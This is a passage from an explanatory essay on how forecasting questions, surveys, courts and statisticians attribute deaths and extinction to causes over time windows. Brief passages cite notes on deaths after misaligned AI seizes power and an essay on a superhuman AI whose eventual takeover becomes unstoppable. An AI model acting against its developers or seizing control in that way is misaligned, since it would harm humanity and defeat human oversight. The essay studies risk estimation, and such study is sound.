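Many American courts dropped the rule for the same reason. In May 1994 Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart. Bowdery's heart stopped during surgery, the lack of oxygen destroyed his higher brain functions, and he remained in a coma until a kidney infection killed him in August 1995. The Tennessee Supreme Court abolished the year-and-a-day rule and let Rogers's murder conviction stand. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that Tennessee could apply the change to him. The Court called the rule obsolete and noted that the vast majority of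 jurisdictions that had recently considered it had abolished it.

The best argument for keeping the year-and-a-day rule had little to do with causes. A British committee defended it in 1980 on the ground that nobody should remain at risk of a murder charge almost indefinitely. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong replied that this is a reason to limit prosecutions, and it agreed with the scholar D. E. C. Yale that the rule was really a limitation period. That argument doesn't apply to claims about extinction, which expose nobody to prosecution. The medieval worry about evidence is still fair, because it is harder to connect a war to a death 45 years later than to a death the next morning. Weak evidence is a reason to be less confident that the war was the cause, but it doesn't justify a firm conclusion that it was not.

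A window also needs a starting point. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong imagines someone who plants a bomb on 1 January 1991 that explodes on 2 January 1992. The year and a day seems to have run from the explosion, so the bomber would be guilty of homicide if a victim died at any time in 1992, even though the bomb was planted more than a year and a day earlier. A person who catches the plague in 2040 and dies within a week has likewise died one week after the infection but ten years after the war. A one-year window that starts with the infection would include anyone who dies that quickly, while one that starts with the war would exclude everyone the plague killed.

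### The underlying cause of death

Doctors also look past the final illness, but they do not stop at the last free act. The World Health Organization asks them to record the *underlying cause*, which is the disease or injury that started the train of events leading to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. Similarly, although Bowdery died of a kidney infection, the county medical examiner attributed his death to oxygen loss in the brain "secondary to a stab wound to the heart".

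If we treat humanity as the patient, the same reasoning leads back to the war of 2030, which started the train of events. But the war would not appear on individual victims' death certificates, because a doctor traces illness and injury in one body. By that method, a person who starved in 2033 died of starvation, a person infected in 2040 died of the plague, and the last person on Earth might die of a heart attack.

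Officials sometimes use a time limit instead of this reasoning because it is much quicker. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, England's daily death count included anyone who died after testing positive, even if they had recovered and died of something unrelated months later. In August 2020 the government restricted the main count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which cut the published total by several thousand. The new count left out patients who died of COVID-19 after five weeks in intensive care, but still included anyone who tested positive and died in a car crash the following week.

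These errors were tolerable because COVID-19 usually killed within weeks and statisticians could check the total against death certificates. Hunger after a war takes much longer to kill, so a 28-day limit that started with the outbreak of war would miss nearly all of the famine deaths.

### Deaths that nobody can trace

Suppose a man spends his savings on a new roof after a hurricane, and six years later he dies because he can't afford his heart medicine. No doctor would write "hurricane" on his death certificate. Statisticians can still detect such deaths in a large population by comparing the number of people who died with the number who would normally have died. The difference is called *excess mortality*.

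Young and Hsiang (2024), in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, applied this method to all 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the coast of the contiguous United States between 1930 and 2015. They followed monthly death rates in each state for 20 years after every storm. Because the timing and path of a storm are close to random, they could compare each state after a storm with the same state before it. Their model adjusted for seasons, temperature, long-term trends in each state, and nationwide changes in each month. New storms often arrived while earlier ones were still affecting death rates, so they estimated the typical response to a single storm that, when added up over all the storms, best matched the death records.

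One study found that death rates stayed above normal for 172 months (just over 14 years) after a storm, peaking after nearly six years. The average storm brought forward the deaths of roughly 7,170 to 11,430 people, while official statistics give an average of 24 direct deaths per storm. Almost all the extra infant deaths came more than 21 months after the storm, among babies conceived after it struck.

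Young and Hsiang also published a curve that approximates the monthly excess deaths, and we can use it to calculate how much of the excess a shorter window would leave out. The last column assumes a total of 9,000 deaths, near the middle of their range.

| Length of the window | Share of the excess deaths | Deaths per storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1% | 80 |
| 1 year | 6% | 530 |
| 5 years | 39% | 3,500 |
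| 10 years | 83% | 7,400 |
| 172 months | 100% | 9,000 |

The table helps explain why another study found only about 100 deaths per storm, rather than several thousand. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* (Parks, Kontis and colleagues, 2023) counted excess deaths only in the month of each storm and the month after, and found about 18,000 for 179 storms. The average roughly matches the 80 in the table's first row, though the study covered different years and its total includes only the counties and years in which an increase was at least 95% probable. Even this short window could give a much higher number than the official count. For Hurricane Irma in 2017, the study estimated about 1,200 deaths, against an official 97, though the uncertainty range for that storm included zero.

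The 14-year result deserves some caution. Young and Hsiang at first suspected a calculation error. They do not know how the storms kill people so much later, but suggest lost savings, relatives moving away, cuts in public budgets, pollution and stress as possible causes. A single storm adds only about 13 deaths a month in an affected state, so a small mistake about the normal death rate, repeated for 172 months, would change the total a lot. But the effect vanished in four tests that randomly reshuffled the storms, as it should if the storms caused the deaths.

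Wars do not occur at random, and the countries that suffer them often keep poor records, so researchers tend to use a simpler method. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated the indirect deaths in the wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 largely by assuming about four indirect deaths for every direct one, a ratio taken from earlier conflicts. But the ratio varies enormously from war to war, depending on how poor the country already was and how much aid got through. With 100,000 direct deaths, a ratio of two gives 200,000 indirect deaths and a ratio of ten gives a million. A multiplier also can't separate the deaths that a war caused from those that poverty would have caused anyway. And it could not be used for the invented history, in which most people die from an engineered pathogen, because no past war has killed anyone that way.

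### Where the comparison with extinction fails

Young and Hsiang could average over 501 storms and compare places that a storm had hit with places it had missed. Their model removes any change common to the whole country in a given month, so a storm that struck every state equally would have appeared to cause no deaths. A worldwide catastrophe would be a single event with no unaffected places for comparison. Researchers could compare deaths before and after a global war, but they would then attribute to the war the effects of everything else that had changed.

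They would also run out of records. Young and Hsiang needed decades of death records, and failed states do not keep good ones. After 2075 nobody would be left to count the deaths. No later death toll can confirm a forecast that a war would cause human extinction, so the evidence for it has to come from models or from smaller disasters that left survivors.

A population also dies out if its members have too few children, even if they all die of old age. Courts, doctors and statisticians begin with a death and look for its cause, so their methods don't explain why children were never born. The survivors of 2041 might have too few children because of lasting damage from the plague, a food shortage that can be traced to the war, or their own decision not to raise a family in such a world.

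## How do forecasting questions and surveys define "caused by"?

People who write forecasting questions have to choose a rule for what counts as a cause before they know what will happen. Careful writers publish *resolution criteria*, which set out what has to happen for the answer to be yes and who decides if people disagree. Surveys rarely have any, so each respondent decides what "causing" means.

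### The one-year rule

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, has one of the more detailed rules for what counts as "caused by". The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were experts, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about near-term politics and economics.

In one question, the institute asked how likely it was that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. It avoided the word "war" so that nobody would have to decide whether a terrorist attack counted as one.

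The rules count deaths if nuclear weapons are their "direct or proximate cause". They include deaths from a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, even if the explosions alone kill far fewer than 10%. They define a proximate cause by the but-for test: the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons "within one year prior to the event". To apply the test, a forecaster can imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If that would not have made the event dramatically less likely, the weapons were not a proximate cause. (Courts use the same term for a further limit that they add after the but-for test.)

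The words "the event" are ambiguous. Crops could fail for several years after a nuclear war, and many people would starve more than a year after the last explosion, as stocks ran out. If "the event" means the explosions, those victims don't count. In the invented history, the war and the hunger after it kill about 1.3 billion people by 2034. Spread evenly over four years, that is roughly 320 million deaths in the first year, or less than 4% of humanity, so the answer would be no, even though the rules expressly include nuclear winter.

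If the event is the famine as a whole, the weapons only need to have been involved in the year before it began, and everyone it kills within a five-year period counts. The institute probably meant this, since otherwise the nuclear winter clause would cover only the people who starved quickly. The window would then still include slow deaths but exclude later disasters, such as a pathogen that an armed group releases nine years after the war.

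The test also gives the wrong answer for the backup war. If the weapons of 2030 had failed, the war of 2032 would have led to the same famine, so on a literal reading nuclear weapons did not cause the famine, even though it followed a nuclear war. The test gives the right answer for the twin wars, because it covers the weapons used in both, and there would have been no famine if all of them had failed. The rules leave disputed cases to a panel of experts, who would presumably decide that nuclear weapons caused the famine in both cases.

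The tournament's extinction questions are simpler. One asked for the probability that such incidents "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives a matching question about AI. If we applied the one-year limit here and took the fall below 5,000 as the event, a nuclear war could count only if it killed almost everyone within about a year. Forecasters don't seem to have read the question that way, because uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major reason they disagreed about it.

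### Looser rules

The institute used a shorter definition in a later project. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that the world's population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, "with AI being a proximate cause of such reduction". The word "a" allows for more than one proximate cause. If the armed group of 2039 had needed an AI system to design its pathogen, AI would be a proximate cause in the but-for sense, and so would the pathogen and probably the war.

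Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a set of questions called the Ragnarök series. They require the catastrophe to be "principally due to" the named cause, so in most cases only one cause can qualify. The threshold for a global catastrophe is the usual one, at least 10% of people dead within five years, and near-extinction also requires the population to fall by at least 95% within 25 years. This makes the attribution window much longer than one year. For example, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), a question about catastrophes from "other" risks closes at the end of 2099 and resolves at the end of 2124. A 95% loss from 8.5 billion would still leave 425 million people alive, 85,000 times the XPT's threshold.

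Ryan Greenblatt uses a much stricter outcome and a much longer window in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt guesses that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems (systems acting against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power. Extinction here means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

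"Dead" here includes people whom the AI has changed against their will into someone extremely different, and excludes people who agreed to have their minds copied into a computer. Greenblatt also excludes cases where humans make an informed decision to die out when they could have continued. So if the survivors of 2041 could have rebuilt but chose to have no children, their dying out would not count as extinction.

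The 300-year time limit is easy to overlook when combining this estimate with another. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. Multiplying by 25% gives a 10% chance of a takeover within ten years *followed by* extinction at some point in the next three centuries. The chance of extinction within ten years could be far lower. Greenblatt imagined most deaths coming within a few years of the takeover, but thought full extinction might take considerably longer.

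The table applies each rule to the original history. For the two AI rules, it substitutes the war or the pathogen for AI.

| Rule | War of 2030 | Pathogen of 2039 | When the outcome is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT nuclear catastrophe, if each death is "the event" | Probably not | Not covered | Probably never |
| XPT nuclear catastrophe, if the famine is "the event" | Yes | Not covered | By 2034 |
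| XPT nuclear extinction, but-for test with no window | Yes | Not covered | 2070 |
| XPT nuclear extinction, with one year between weapons and the fall below 5,000 | No | Not covered | Never |
| McCaslin and colleagues: "a proximate cause" of a fall below 5,000 | Yes in the but-for sense, probably not in the legal sense | Yes | 2070 |
| Metaculus: near-extinction "principally due to" the cause | Doubtful | Yes | 2041 |
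| Redwood Research: everyone dead within 300 years and because of the trigger | Yes | Yes | 2075 |

It is unclear whether the war counts as the cause under the Metaculus wording. Within five years of the war 15% of humanity has died, and within eleven years almost 96% has, so the war passes both numerical tests. But most of those people die of the plague, and "principally" seems to refer to the cause that mattered most. The but-for test can't identify that cause, because it treats every necessary condition alike.

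### How wording changes the answers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In the basic extinction question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or disempower humanity in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The question had no deadline and no rule for deciding whether AI had caused the outcome. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

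Other participants received different versions. When the question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, the median rose to 10%. That cannot be right as a pair of probabilities, since losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction:

P(loss of control causes extinction) ≤ P(AI advances cause extinction)

Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that a specific mechanism is easier to imagine than "advances". Asking separately about famine, war and engineered pathogens would probably have the same effect, and may produce estimates that are each too high.

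AI Impacts also gave some participants a version of the question that ended "within the next 100 years". The median answer was 5%, the same as for the version without a time limit. Perhaps most respondents already had the coming century in mind.

Another question was how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction was only an example, so a respondent could have had a permanent dictatorship in mind. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of the researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance of consequences "as serious as human extinction", which is accurate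 but easy to misread as a finding about extinction alone.

The XPT asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but a follow-up survey asked about extinction without specifying a cause. The 78 superforecasters who answered the follow-up had given a median of 0.225% during the tournament. The follow-up asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, had arrived by 2070, and then to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 1%.

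Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts of extinction risk when they assume AGI. But the second question, read literally, covers extinction from any cause, including an asteroid strike, and not just extinction caused by AI. We should therefore compare the answers with the superforecasters' forecast of extinction from any cause. Across the whole tournament, the median for that was also 1%, which would mean that AGI adds nothing to the risk. Hardly any of the superforecasters can have meant this. Most probably answered as if the question still said "caused by AI", so the quadrupling may be real, but the question as written can't establish it.

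Another Forecasting Research Institute project asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk to forecast the same two outcomes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. They disagreed much less about whether AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years, through a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how bad things would get and how soon, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

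The way a survey is reported can change the question people appear to have answered. In its LEAP surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of the panel would eventually say that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

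### Same words, different people

Different groups can also give very different answers to an identically worded question. The median forecast for nuclear extinction by 2100 was 0.074% among the XPT superforecasters, 0.55% among the nuclear experts, and 2% among a separate sample of college graduates. The experts' figure was more than seven times the superforecasters', but on nuclear *catastrophe* it was only twice as high (8% against 4%). The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, an intermediate effect, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

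Several surveys in 2026 asked about AI. At first sight their results are wildly inconsistent.

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, for comparison | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 attendees of a summit on existential security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
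| March 2026 | 89 people at a public talk at Harvard | The 2023 wording, assuming AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | 50% before the talk, 70% after |
| May–June 2026 | Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel | An AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| November 2026 | 241 AI language models | The 2023 wording | 10% |

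The last row allows the cleanest comparison because Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, copied the 2023 question word for word. The difference from the researchers' answers therefore comes mainly from asking models instead of people. The models' answers varied far less, with the middle 90% running from 3.5% to 15.8%, against 0% to 70% for the researchers. This narrow range is weak evidence about the actual risk. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

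Kauk also asked each model for the most likely primary cause if the outcome occurred. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers, competition between AI developers or militaries made up 10%, and malicious use almost never appeared. These percentages show how often the models picked each cause as the most likely, not each cause's share of the risk. If every model had assigned a 60% probability to loss of control being the main cause and 40% to competition, all of the answers would have been loss of control. The categories also overlap, because the description of competition included people ceding control to AI systems. The prompt included a warning that the causes can interact.

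The Harvard survey differed from the 2023 survey in both its respondents and its wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to hear Soares present the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. They also told respondents to assume little outside interference with AI companies, which rules out much of what might prevent a disaster. The results don't show how much of the 45-point gap between the medians came from the audience and how much from the assumption.

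The effect of the talk is easier to isolate, because the same people answered the same question about an hour apart. The median rose by 20 points, but only because respondents chose between wide bands and the median moved up by one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

The summit's respondents were leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, so most had chosen their careers because they think the danger is serious. Their estimate covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not just AI.

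The LEAP question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, sets a much lower threshold, which is enough to explain the high forecasts. Superforecasters also gave a higher figure than experts, reversing the usual order. In the XPT, the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The panels and years differ, but the result fits the pattern for nuclear war, where superforecasters readily expect disasters but doubt that they would lead to extinction.

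Personal estimates are even harder to compare. People in the AI industry often quote their "p(doom)", but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) explains that some mean literal extinction while others include wider disasters. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these numbers which of them thinks extinction is more likely overall, because Williams's overall estimate would also depend on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

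### Causes that do not add up

Question writers often split the total risk into named causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, about 0.012% for natural and engineered pathogens together, and 0.0043% for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. These add up to about 0.47%, but the median for the tournament's separate question about extinction from any cause was 1%.

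The medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose Ann sees a 1% risk from AI and none from war, Bob sees a 1% risk from war and none from AI, and Cara sees no risk from either. The median is zero for AI and zero for war, but 1% for the total. The missing half therefore doesn't show that superforecasters assign that risk to causes nobody listed, though some of them may. Climate change, for example, had no question of its own.

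Overlap pushes the sum in the other direction. Imagine a 0.1% chance that war alone ends humanity, a 0.1% chance that a pathogen alone does, and a 0.1% chance that a war leads to the release of a pathogen, as in the invented history. The total is 0.3%. Under a but-for rule, war and the pathogen each get 0.2%, which makes 0.4%. A set of named risks could therefore add up exactly to the total while the forecasters still expected a good deal of danger from unlisted causes. (How to divide the shared part is a separate problem.)

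The Metaculus wording avoids most of this double counting, and the series includes an "other" category for the remaining causes. Even so, the separate forecasts of a global catastrophe by 2100 at one time added up to about 14%, while the crowd put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at about 24%. A version of the crowd forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with good records was lower, but still above 14%. Different people had answered each question, which may be enough to explain the gap.

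The wording "principally due to" can hide indirect pathways. In September 2023, the weighted Metaculus forecasts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2.86% from nuclear war and 0.00% from climate change or geoengineering. If a drought led two states into a nuclear war, most people would count the catastrophe under nuclear war. Climate change could therefore add a good deal to the risk and still get a forecast of zero, as long as something else caused most of the deaths.

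### Questions nobody will be alive to settle

Forecasting platforms normally reward honesty with a scoring rule. Suppose your true probability of extinction is p and you report q. Under a common rule, the logarithmic score, your expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q = p. If humanity dies out, though, nobody collects the score, so the first term is worth nothing to you. The second term is highest when q = 0. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore report no risk at all.

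Metaculus users have joked about this strategy, and some worry that others follow it. For questions about 2100, the incentive is probably too weak to matter. One rough calculation multiplied a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists by then, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that such a user still cares, which gives about one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive at those odds. The incentive is stronger for questions that end within a few years, but weaker for questions about catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, since most forecasters would survive to be scored.

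In the XPT, the institute tried another solution, *reciprocal scoring*. For dates after 2030, forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The institute rewarded them for predicting the others accurately. Forecasters who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

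People who are good at predicting opinions may also be good at predicting events, and Hadshar cites some evidence that this holds over short periods. But superforecasters are a small group who often talk to one another, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a shared misreading of the question. If everyone took "within one year prior to the event" to exclude slow famine deaths, the forecasters who expected that mistake would score best.

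Even if many people survived, they could not confirm some outcomes in any useful time. The project with worried and sceptical forecasters defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse meant a world population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, continuously for at least a million years. This definition is clear and captures permanence well, but a judge in 2100 could not apply it.

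Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, accept that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to settle, by which time it could be too late to act, and they recommend a mixture of questions. McCaslin and colleagues put a version of this into practice by interviewing 24 experts and superforecasters about events that would change their minds about extinction from AI, then turning the answers into 75 questions with earlier dates. One is whether AI systems in some country will do any of several things by 2030, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year.

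People will be around to settle that question, but they may still argue about the cause. For example, if officials order the freeze and software carries it out, they may disagree about whether the AI system froze the assets. The early questions also can't show whether the final forecast was right. They measure how much an event would change a forecaster's mind, and a forecaster can be wrong about that too.

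*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the stronger position stated in its title. The XPT gives some support to this view, since the experts' and superforecasters' medians for AI differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion. Better definitions would not close that gap, but they would make it possible to tell whether two people with different estimates disagree about the world or are using different definitions.

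## What does a time limit change?

Since humanity will die out eventually anyway, a war or a pathogen can only bring extinction forward. Likewise, Bennett (1987) points out in *Event-causation* that no event makes someone die who would otherwise never have died. A cause changes only the date, so the deadline in "by year T" can determine whether X looks like a serious danger or no danger at all.

### Hastening and delaying

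The philosopher Jonathan Bennett noticed that people count something that hastens an event as a cause of it, but not something that delays it. Suppose heavy rain soaks a forest in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain delayed the burning, but nobody would say it caused the fire. If April had been dry and lightning had burned the forest in May, we would call that lightning the cause, even if the June storm would have burned the forest a month later. On Bennett's view, to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never".

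This rule gives a sensible result in the backup war case, where the but-for test fails. The war of 2030 brought extinction forward from 2077 to 2075, so it counts as a cause.

There are exceptions in both directions. Bennett imagines a patient whose blood clot is about to kill him. A massage clears the clot but starts a different process that kills him two hours later, so the massage both delays his death and causes it. Likewise, if the war of 2032 would have been worse and left nobody alive by 2070, the war of 2030 delayed human extinction by five years but still caused it. An event can also hasten an outcome without causing it. Suppose the armed group plans to release its pathogen in October 2039, learns that inspectors will search its building that month, and acts in September. The inspection hastened the release, but most of us would say the group released the pathogen in spite of the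 inspection.

Philosophers disagree about why hastening matters so much. Jonathan Schaffer has suggested that hasteners close off chances to intervene while delayers create them, and that we care more about losing chances. Others think what matters is whether the earlier event made the later one harder to avoid. That would explain the inspection case, where the inspection moved the release forward but also made it easier to prevent. Schaffer's point matters for extinction even if it doesn't settle the meaning of "cause", because somebody might use five extra years to prevent the extinction altogether.

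### Comparing all the possible dates

Before the trigger, nobody knows when humanity will die out, so we have to compare probabilities. Write T for the year of extinction, and let

F₁(t) = P(T ≤ t if X happens)

F₀(t) = P(T ≤ t if somebody prevents X)

X raises the risk of extinction by year t if F₁(t) is greater than F₀(t). In the earlier example, the probability of extinction by 2100 was 4 in 1,000 with the war and 1 in 1,000 without it, so the war raises the risk by 3 in 1,000.

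Whether an event raises the risk of extinction can depend on the deadline. Suppose the war also frightens governments into destroying their most dangerous weapons. The probability of extinction by 2500 might then be 3% with the war and 5% without it, so the war would lower the risk by 2500 even though it raises the risk by 2100. As the deadline moves further away, the probabilities with and without any given cause both approach 100%, and the difference between them shrinks toward zero.

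We can avoid choosing a deadline by asking how many years X removes from humanity's expected future, which is the sum of F₁(t) − F₀(t) over all years. But this number depends mostly on distant dates, which we know least about. An extra 1% chance of dying out now removes ten years in expectation if humanity would otherwise last a thousand years, and ten thousand years if it would last a million.

### Which event has to come before the deadline?

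If everyone on Earth became permanently infertile in 2027, humanity would be doomed at once, but the youngest people would be only 73 in 2100, and many of them would still be alive. The claim "Infertility will cause human extinction by 2100" would be true if the deadline applies to the trigger or the point of no return, but false if it applies to the last death. Whether extinction in the invented history meets a 2050 deadline depends on the same choice, because the war happened in 2030 and extinction was unavoidable by about 2041, but the last person died in 2075.

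Ecologists have studied delays of this kind in other species. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), by the ecologist David Tilman and colleagues, describes a model in which even the most abundant species can die out after people clear part of their habitat, though they often seem safe at first because many individuals remain. In the model, moderate destruction eventually wipes out the strongest competitor in the remaining patches, and further destruction dooms more species, from the best competitors to the poorest. Tilman and colleagues called these future losses a debt because the species disappear generations after the damage.

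In *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (2016), Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues estimated the delays between habitat clearing and extinction from 385 observations in 43 studies. For birds in a fragment of 10 square kilometres, the first extinction comes within ten years, but half of the expected extinctions have still not happened after 351 years. No single lag describes these losses, because they are rapid at first and then much slower. A 50-year limit would miss more than half of the extinctions that the clearing caused.

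The delay also seems to depend on how long a species lives. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports that, across 147 remnants of European grassland, the old landscape predicted the number of specialist long-lived plant species better than the present landscape did, which suggests that some of those species are still going extinct. Short-lived butterflies showed no such delayed loss over about 40 years. That period spans many butterfly generations but fewer than two human ones, so the survival of some people for decades after a catastrophe would be weak evidence that humanity had escaped extinction.

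The fossil record contains much longer delays. Some groups of animals survive a mass extinction but never recover their diversity. In 2002 the palaeontologist David Jablonski called these groups "dead clades walking". Penn State's *'Dead clades walking'* gives the example of Strophomenida, an order of shellfish that lasted another hundred million years after its "death sentence". The mass extinction probably left the order with fewer species and so more vulnerable to later events, but after such a long delay it is hard to believe that it made the order's extinction inevitable. A war could weaken humanity in the same way, raising the probability of extinction in every later year without making it certain.

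Even a real extinction debt does not mean the point of no return has passed. Halley and colleagues stress that people can still prevent many of the losses by restoring habitat before species start to disappear. A doomed species, in this sense, is one that will die out if nobody helps it.

### Can anyone identify a point of no return?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues that this earlier moment matters in the essay *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*. Suppose a company has a superhuman AI system that nobody knows how to control. The company keeps it locked up, but competitors will soon build and release their own. The AI systems might need years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop them. Kokotajlo concludes that people planning to reduce the risk should focus on the date when they lose most of their influence over the outcome.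 A career plan that produces results only after that date is useless, even if the disaster is still decades away.

One reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The reader gave the example of a falling ball, which passes that point when it is moving too fast for a net to hold, so the point comes later if the net is stronger. The reader also thought that real-world influence fades gradually, with no identifiable date on which everything went wrong. Kokotajlo largely agreed and replied that the essay had defined the point relative to a group of people and the influence they have now.

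We can make the point of no return more precise by choosing a threshold. For example, it could be the first date on which the best plan available to anyone has less than a 1% chance of preventing extinction. This definition is clear enough to reason about, but nobody could observe the date, because humanity might survive by luck after passing it, or die out after wasting a good chance to survive. The point of no return is therefore useful for planning but a poor way to settle a forecast.

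A forecasting question can instead set the deadline for a visible event that comes before extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2023 project with sceptical and worried forecasters, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes in full. The project counted a collapse as an existential catastrophe if the population stayed below one million for a million years, beginning before 2100. In the version of the invented history that starts thirty years later, with a war in 2060, the last person dies in 2105, too late for extinction by 2100. But if the survivors' numbers shrink at a steady rate, the population falls below one million in about 2086 and never recovers, so on a literal reading that history contains an existential catastrophe by 2100.

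### The arithmetic of hazard and lag

A *hazard rate* is the probability that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is h every year, the probability that the event happens at some time in n years is

C = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

because avoiding the event means avoiding it n times in a row. To convert a cumulative probability C back into a yearly rate, we use

h = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

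A hazard rate of 0.5% a year gives a 39% chance over a century. Multiplying the rate by 100 would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a century more than once if the event would happen repeatedly in it. Multiplication is accurate enough for very small risks. Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century corresponds to an annual rate of about 0.18%.

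This example compares two invented causes over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. The slow cause has a trigger with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. If the trigger happens, it has a 10% chance of leading to extinction exactly 45 years later. The fast cause has a 0.03% chance each year of killing everyone immediately.

The probability that the slow cause's trigger happens by the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.995⁷⁴, or 31%. Multiplying by the 10% chance of extinction gives 3.1%. If extinction itself has to happen by the end of 2100, the trigger must come by 2055, which leaves 29 years and lowers the probability to 10% of 1 − 0.995²⁹, or about 1.35%. The probability for the fast cause is 1 − 0.9997⁷⁴, or 2.2%, under either rule.

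| What has to happen in time | Slow cause | Fast cause |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger by 2100, with extinction at any later date | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| The point of no return by 2100, if it comes 11 years after the slow trigger | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 1.35% | 2.2% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Extinction by 2100 and within 40 years of the trigger | 0% | 2.2% |

The slow cause is the greater danger in the first two rows and the smaller one in the rest, although neither cause changes between rows. In the last row, an attribution window excludes the slow cause entirely, much as the year-and-a-day rule once kept slow deaths from counting as homicide.

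Someone deciding what to prevent this century should probably use the first row, since it includes every extinction that would start in that time. Estimating whether anyone will be alive in 2101 requires the third row. If one forecaster estimates the slow cause by its trigger and another estimates the fast cause by the last death, their numbers should not be ranked together.

The zero for 2050 depends on the lag being exactly 45 years. If half of the fatal chains took 20 years and half took 70, the average would still be 45, but the slow cause would have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity by 2050. Its score for 2100 would barely change, at 1.3%. A forecaster who knows only the average lag therefore can't rule out an early extinction.

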